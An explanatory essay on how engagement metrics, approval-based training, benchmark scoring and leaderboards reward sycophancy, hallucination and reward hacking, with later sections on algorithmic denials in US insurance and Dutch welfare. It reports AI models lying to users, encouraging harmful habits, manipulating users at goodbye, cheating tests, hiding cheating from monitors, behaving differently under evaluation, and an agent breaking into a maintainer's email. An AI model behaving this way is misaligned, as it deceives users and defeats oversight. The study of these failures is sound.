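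Return visits are probably a better proxy than viewing time. Someone may stay on a feed too long on impulse, but she usually has a chance to think before opening an app again the next day. The proxy fails if she comes back for advice she wrongly believes is good. How often that happens depends on whether people can tell when an assistant is flattering them.

### Whether people prefer the flattering assistant

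In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases, although the community had judged all of the posters to be in the wrong.

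They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the sycophantic version and people who got the other version, for the live chats and one of the imagined disputes.

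| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

Users therefore rated the version that left them less willing to repair a relationship more highly. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) notes that they also rated both versions as equally objective. This makes sycophancy harder to correct than a feed full of things people regret watching. Facebook could find out what its users disliked by asking them, but a survey will not reveal flattery that people mistake for a fair opinion. It also leaves out the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology.

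One weakness of the comparison is that participants may have been avoiding a scolding. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the less agreeable chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They had no neutral version, partly because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

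In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

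In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. An operator's A/B test would be unlikely to detect even a large effect of this kind, because it records only what people do with the chatbot.

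More reassuringly, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because its answers also contained useful information. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted the chatbot. It offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted that it would move people towards their initial leanings.

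Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a second version to be even more sycophantic. People found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were somewhat less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

These results are more compatible than they first appear. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval in personal quarrels, where approval is especially welcome. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount of flattery with an extreme amount, mostly on questions where flattery is of little use. Demand for a model could rise with flattery up to a point and then fall. In that case, a model as fawning as HH would lose users, but companies would still have little reason to make their models franker than users like.

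Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. So the companies had not been competing by making their models more and more flattering, at least up to the spring of 2026. However, the comparison covers only first replies, and the worst cases at OpenAI involved people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over weeks.

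### Training on approval alone

Unlike the experiments above, one by Williams and colleagues trained a model on its users' reactions, with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and let it talk to these simulated users, which gave positive or negative feedback. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those that had received especially good or bad feedback.

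In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting easy to manipulate. The model still learned to encourage those users' harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by hints about each user's character. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

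It would be hard to find such a problem with an A/B test. Suppose that the 2%, which is 16 million people on a service with 800 million users, are much happier with the new model and everyone else feels the same as before. The average rating goes up a little, which the company sees as a modest improvement.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Adding large amounts of ordinary safety data to training did little to reduce it, although it improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

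The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but gives little evidence of how often real products behave this way. The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had designed them to. The models were also small by current standards, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was only one of several, and others counteracted it. But the result weakens the idea that a company can safely optimise for approval as long as most of its users have good judgement.

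### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, depend even more directly on users staying. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. Two people judged whether each reply tried to keep the user from leaving through emotional tactics, such as guilt or a hint that the companion had something more to tell.

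| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps, which average 37.4%, all sold premium features, and three of them also showed adverts. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), sold no premium features at the time. The contrast is suggestive, but the comparison group is a single app. The audit also does not establish whether the companies wrote these replies into their products, selected for them through testing, or never removed something the models had learned from human dialogue.

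A companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly varied its reply. After a plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Guilt, pressure and pretending to grab the person's arm also prolonged the chat, but by less.

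Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, though a dashboard would count their messages as engagement.

These tactics can also drive customers away. In a final experiment, people who saw manipulative replies were more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Replies that hinted at something more to say had kept people longest, and few of them had objected to these in the earlier experiment. An operator that tested all the tactics and kept the most profitable would probably drop the needy replies and keep the hints.

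### How assistants earn their money

ChatGPT carried no adverts in April 2025, so the GPT-4o case cannot be a result of advertising. OpenAI earned money from subscriptions and from businesses, and it needed billions of dollars from investors, whom user growth helped to persuade. A subscription service has its own reason to please people, because subscribers can cancel and free users who keep returning may one day pay.

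OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that adverts were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The company calls advertising one pillar of its income, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and fees from developers who use its models. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and adverts help pay for its free tier. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000.

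OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annualized rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). That rate may not last, since it is based on the busiest shopping days. Even at that rate, advertising brings in less than $3 a year per weekly user.

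Advertising changes how much a long conversation is worth to OpenAI. A subscriber pays the same fee however much she uses ChatGPT, and each extra answer uses computing power that OpenAI must pay for, so the company gains if she gets what she needs quickly and renews. A free user who sees adverts can bring in more money by staying longer. In August 2025, six months before it began showing adverts to free users, OpenAI said that less time in the product is often a sign of success.

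### An incentive or a failed test

OpenAI says its tests missed the problem, and much of the evidence supports this. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, withdrew HH within days, and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches. It then replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model that some customers disliked, which a company that cared only about retention would have hesitated to do.

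Incentives also influence which tests a company has. OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Two years later, its launch process still had no test for sycophancy, although its own staff had discussed the risk and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had first built the measurements it needed for growth, and when testers' doubts conflicted with those measurements, the doubts looked like the weaker evidence.

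OpenAI's actions after April are more informative because by then it knew about the problem. It went back to GG, which was also sycophantic, to keep gains in mathematics and coding, which suggests it was motivated more by competition over capability than by a wish to flatter users. The "Code Orange" is more direct evidence of concern about retention, since Turley named the safer model's failure to connect with users as a problem and the accompanying memo set a target for daily use.

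A chatbot can become warmer without becoming sycophantic again. Cheng and colleagues varied the friendliness of replies separately from their content, and found that friendliness had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right. OpenAI could therefore have given its customers the warmth they missed without the unearned agreement. Frankness also seems technically feasible, since Cheng's team found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

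HH looks like a mistake that OpenAI made under pressure to grow and then corrected, partly because its most vocal users complained. A mildly sycophantic model would not provoke such complaints. It could pass an A/B test, and users could like it and return the next day. Even a company that measured the model's sycophancy exactly would lose some of that approval and retention by reducing it.

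## How benchmarks and leaderboards reward the wrong behaviour

OpenAI chose its April 2025 update based partly on a private A/B test. Developers also compete on public tests, which let outsiders compare models from different companies. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a *leaderboard* ranks models by their scores.

Few customers can try dozens of models on their own work, so a high rank helps a developer sell its models. It also attracts investors, recruits and press coverage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmarks influence research directions and funding decisions. Developers also use the scores when they choose training data, algorithms and which version of a model to release.

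Companies publish results on many of the same tests. Google and OpenAI, for example, have both reported scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). A flaw in a shared benchmark gives every developer the same bad incentive, while a flaw in a private test affects only one company's products. A developer that ignores the shared incentive falls in the rankings.

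### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

A language model *hallucinates* when it presents a plausible falsehood as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen, and it learns them more reliably if it sees them more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that after this stage the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

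Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, it scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

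Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. If t is the confidence below which a model should abstain, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 50% sure expects 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it does better to abstain and score 0. The table gives the expected score from answering at other levels of confidence.

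| Cost of a wrong answer | 30% sure | 50% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (t = 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −1.8 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | −6 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Some human exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. Most AI benchmarks do not. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues took from popular leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge marks answers out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors. AI judges also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

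*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows what the score per 100 questions would be with a point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
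| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so a lack of knowledge does not explain GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy.

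Scoring by accuracy can also discourage developers from reducing wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also fell for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so all four models would have scored lower on an accuracy leaderboard even though they had become more reliable. When each wrong answer was penalised by one point, all four models' scores rose.

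### Objections to the argument

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer is not always a guess. A model may have learned a common misconception, in which case it is confident and a penalty for wrong answers will not stop it from answering. Having it answer twice would not help much, since it would probably make the same mistake both times. Some answers marked wrong are also valid but missing from the grader's list.

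Choosing the right penalty for wrong answers is also hard. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, and that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. They therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question. This tests whether a model can adjust its caution to stated stakes, but not whether it can judge the stakes for itself, which is what users mostly need.

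There is less evidence about what developers do. The experiment shows that a developer seeking high accuracy would score worse by adopting the remedy, but not that any developer has rejected a remedy for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test. *Why language models hallucinate* also concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first paper, and blaming shared benchmarks suits a company that chooses its own training methods. The arithmetic is still correct, and it applies to any developer that wants a high rank.

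### How far scoring has changed

By late 2026, some prominent tests penalised wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 would lead a ranking by accuracy alone, with 68% correct, but its score implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong.

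Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. When Gemini 3 Pro led an earlier version of the benchmark in late 2025, its rate was 88%, according to the news site The Decoder. In a spring 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 17%. The lowest is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. The question set changed in October 2026, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the best models have clearly become much better at abstaining. The improvement is uneven, since Fable 5.1's results imply a rate of about 69%.

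Kalai and colleagues wanted the existing benchmarks to change, because developers can neglect a separate hallucination test if the main rankings still reward guessing. This has happened only in part. A legal benchmark on the same site now gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, and Anthropic used a net score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. But the site still lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, three of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining.

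### Publishing only the best score

A leaderboard can mislead even when its scoring rule is sensible, if developers choose which scores the public sees. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, was the most influential ranking of chat models in early 2025. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Because the scores come from votes, the ranking shares the weaknesses of any score based on approval.

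Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model under anonymous names and published a score only for the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. No academic laboratory appeared to do this.

To see how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

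Luck matters more when a company can keep its best result. Suppose that every version truly deserves a score of 1200, and that each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single version scores 1200 on average. With two versions, the better score is 1210 unless both were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is

0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205.

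With five versions it is above 1209. Real errors are sometimes larger than 10 points, so the gain keeps growing as a company tests more versions. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which roughly fits the margin of error above, the best of 10 versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from picking the best score at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also objects that the much larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation depend on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. This criticism is fair, and Singh and colleagues report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But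 both sides agree that picking the best score inflates it at first.

New votes correct the error gradually. If a score based on 2,000 votes is 20 points too high, 2,000 new votes will cut the excess to about 10 points, and 6,000 will cut it to about 5. By then the company has already announced its rank. LMArena promised that when a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The published score may also come from a different model than the product. The software developer Simon Willison recalls that the Llama 4 model behind Meta's high ranking was not the one it released to the public.

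LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the system had room for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model was appearing in fewer contests than rival models.

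Private testing also has an effect that new votes won't remove: versions of a model usually differ, so a company that keeps the highest scorer is partly choosing the one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is true only to the extent that votes measure quality. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test made of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replies that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard. The result still suggests that a developer can train for the style of a test without making the model much better at anything else.

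### When the model learns to cheat the test

Guessing and selective publication stay within the rules of the test. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. This is a particular problem for coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps. During training, an agent gets a task such as repairing a bug, edits the code, and receives a reward if the code passes a set of automatic tests. Instead of repairing the bug, it may be able to pass by writing code that detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or by altering the tests.

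Harder tasks need better graders, because training strengthens whatever the agent did in the attempts that passed. If an agent tries to fix an easy bug 100 times, repairs it in 50 attempts and cheats successfully in 2, training will mostly strengthen honest work. If the bug is too hard for the agent, it may still cheat successfully twice but never repair the bug, and then training can only strengthen cheating.

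*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers saw an agent in training learn to end a program before the tests had run, using a code that signals success.

The behaviour can persist in finished models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of 128 attempts at research engineering tasks, but in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR attributed the difference to the model being able to read the scoring code in the first set but usually not in the second. A single overall rate of reward hacking would therefore mean little, because the rate depends heavily on what the agent can see and change.

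In 2026 METR documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. We cannot tell from this count whether cheating has become more or less common without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were scored.

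Developers have a commercial reason to reduce reward hacking, because customers who pay for working software do not want code that only passes its tests. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. OpenAI has also accepted delays over alignment problems in general, for example when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But a fix can hide the problem. When the OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it eventually learned to cheat without writing them down.

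### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, believes that failing to make models want what people want could end in disaster. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

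One argument is that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that models can also recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. Once models are much more capable than the people checking them, a good score may be weak evidence of what they will do when nobody is checking.

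Christiano's main example came from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. In Field's account, the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

This is more worrying than special-casing a test, because the agent deceived a person outside the task. It is still a long way from a takeover. An agent that will do almost anything to finish an assigned task may have no aims beyond it, and people can study its failures and retrain it. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow. He puts the risk of a takeover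 in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Such a takeover would require AI to become far more capable very soon and methods of control to fall behind. His estimates are one expert's judgements, and no measured rate of reward hacking could confirm them.

According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence. The commercial incentive to fix reward hacks has a similar limit. A developer loses customers when they notice cheating, but if neither its graders nor its customers can tell a hacked result from a good one, the developer sees only a better score.

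## How errors persist when other people bear their cost

Customers who catch a coding agent cheating can switch to another, but a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, or a parent whose government wrongly stops a benefit, usually cannot switch. The organisation saves money from its mistake and may never learn of it unless the person affected complains and can prove the error.

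### What a wrong refusal is worth

American health insurance provides unusually good figures on this. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, insurers denied 4.1 million of that year's requests, or 7.7%. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so insurers fully or partly reversed about 9% of all denials.

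Suppose that an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 requests for treatment costing $10,000 each, and that appeals follow these national rates. Patients appeal 115 of the denials and win about 93. The insurer pays for those 93 treatments, which it owed anyway, and keeps about $9.07 million. In general,

saving kept = N × C × (1 − a × r),

where N is the number of wrong denials, C is the cost of each treatment, a is the share that patients appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed. The table changes only the share appealed.

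| Share appealed | Denials reversed | Saving the insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | $9.98 million |
| 11.5% | 93 | $9.07 million |
| 50% | 404 | $5.97 million |
| 100% | 807 | $1.93 million |

Even in the last row the insurer saves money, because losing an appeal only makes it pay what it already owed. To cancel the saving at the national rates, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $98,000 for each reversed denial, nearly ten times the cost of the treatment. This calculation leaves out the costs of handling appeals and of patients who go untreated and come back sicker.

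The 80.7% figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it may not hold for all denials. Patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, and an appeal can include documents that the insurer had not seen. If every reversal corrected an error and every unappealed denial was right, about 9% of all denials would be wrong. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be 81%. An insurer could narrow this range by having doctors re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials, but it would have to pay for the review and would then owe money on any claims it found it had wrongly denied.

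Few people appeal even in traditional Medicare, which the government runs, so private profit does not fully explain why appeals are rare. KFF found that 6.4% appealed in 2022.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Public bodies can also gain from their mistakes. The Dutch state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority came to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud.

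In 2013 the authority began scoring applications with a "risk classification model" trained on past applications marked correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, so an application scored higher the more it resembled earlier incorrect ones. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could not see the reasons for the score. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. The difference is hard to see, since not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score.

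The authority also had to prove that its new methods were efficient, by recovering enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover what the methods cost. The amount recovered had become a proxy for the amount of fraud found, but money taken from innocent families counted equally towards it, so false accusations made the methods look more efficient.

When the model selected a family, the authority suspended its payments and asked the family for more evidence that it was entitled to them. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a signature was missing or the parents had been late paying their own share of the fees. A family with €15,000 in childcare costs could have to repay €14,400 if its income was low, but €5,000 if its income was high. If an official had labelled the parents fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, the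 authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments, and some families lost their homes.

The learning model was responsible for only part of this.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Scored applications, partly on citizenship | Learning model |
| Suspended payments to selected families | Tax authority's procedure |
| Labelled families as fraudsters | Civil servants |
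| Reclaimed whole benefits over small errors | Tax authority's reading of the rules |
| Assumed intent above €3,000 | Fixed threshold |
| Investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 people | Civil servants querying a database |

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, considers it unclear how much the model contributed to the scandal. A model that ignored citizenship would have selected different families, but the procedure would have treated them just as harshly. With milder rules, a wrong score might have meant a few weeks of extra paperwork. The model and the procedure probably also reinforced each other. If a family could not disprove an accusation, its application presumably stayed on record as incorrect, and a later version of the model could learn from that record.

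In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned the government that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. The public learned of the scandal in 2018. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

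The state promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By June 2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, a total of at least €570 million. The government did eventually pay for the errors, but only eight years after the model came into use.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amnesty International had to reconstruct the tax authority's model from official documents. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent two years asking for similar systems across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model, which the journalists then ran themselves.

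From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Some of the people it selected only had to show documents, but others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly sorted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

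The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found deliberate or accidental breaches of the rules in about 21% of cases, so the model would have found breaches in roughly 32%. If so, about two-thirds of the people it sent to investigators had broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another measure of the model's accuracy, called it "essentially random guessing".

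Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city had investigated many of the people in the data because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, so the model may have learned whom the city used to suspect.

To test for bias, the journalists changed selected characteristics of everyone in the data and recalculated their risk scores. People were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be in that group as a single Dutch man's. The journalists did not have the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often.

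Rotterdam had written code to check whether certain groups were over-represented among its high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the code. Later internal tests found bias. The city changed the inputs four times, failed to remove the bias, and suspended the model in 2021.

The incentive to tolerate errors was weaker in Rotterdam than in the childcare case. The city had some reason to want an accurate model because pointless investigations wasted its staff time, though it did not bear the humiliation of home visits. It could also judge the model against its random checks, even if nobody complained. Other Dutch systems remain in dispute. In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

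### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Medicare Advantage also covers stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the health-cost algorithm, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay. The tool compares the patient with similar past patients. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company.

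Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs' main allegations are true. US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises them:

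- UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide on coverage, and threatened to dismiss staff who did not follow it.
- The company knew that the tool was inaccurate, because patients who appeal overturn more than 90% of claim denials.
- When a patient wins an appeal, the company immediately issues another denial, until the patient gives up.
- It pays the few claims that come near the end of the appeals process, so that none can go on to a court.

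According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Potter traces the widely repeated claim of a "90% error rate" to the share of appeals that succeed. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those appeals would provide little evidence about the other 99,800 denials, but the company would keep nearly all of the savings from any that were wrong.

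UnitedHealth rejects this account. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar staff) can approve a stay but cannot deny one. It says they refer doubtful cases to doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, the tool helps coordinators plan the patient's discharge and decide when to review whether the patient still needs to be there. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations again and suggests that some of the plaintiffs' data on reversals also covers other insurers.

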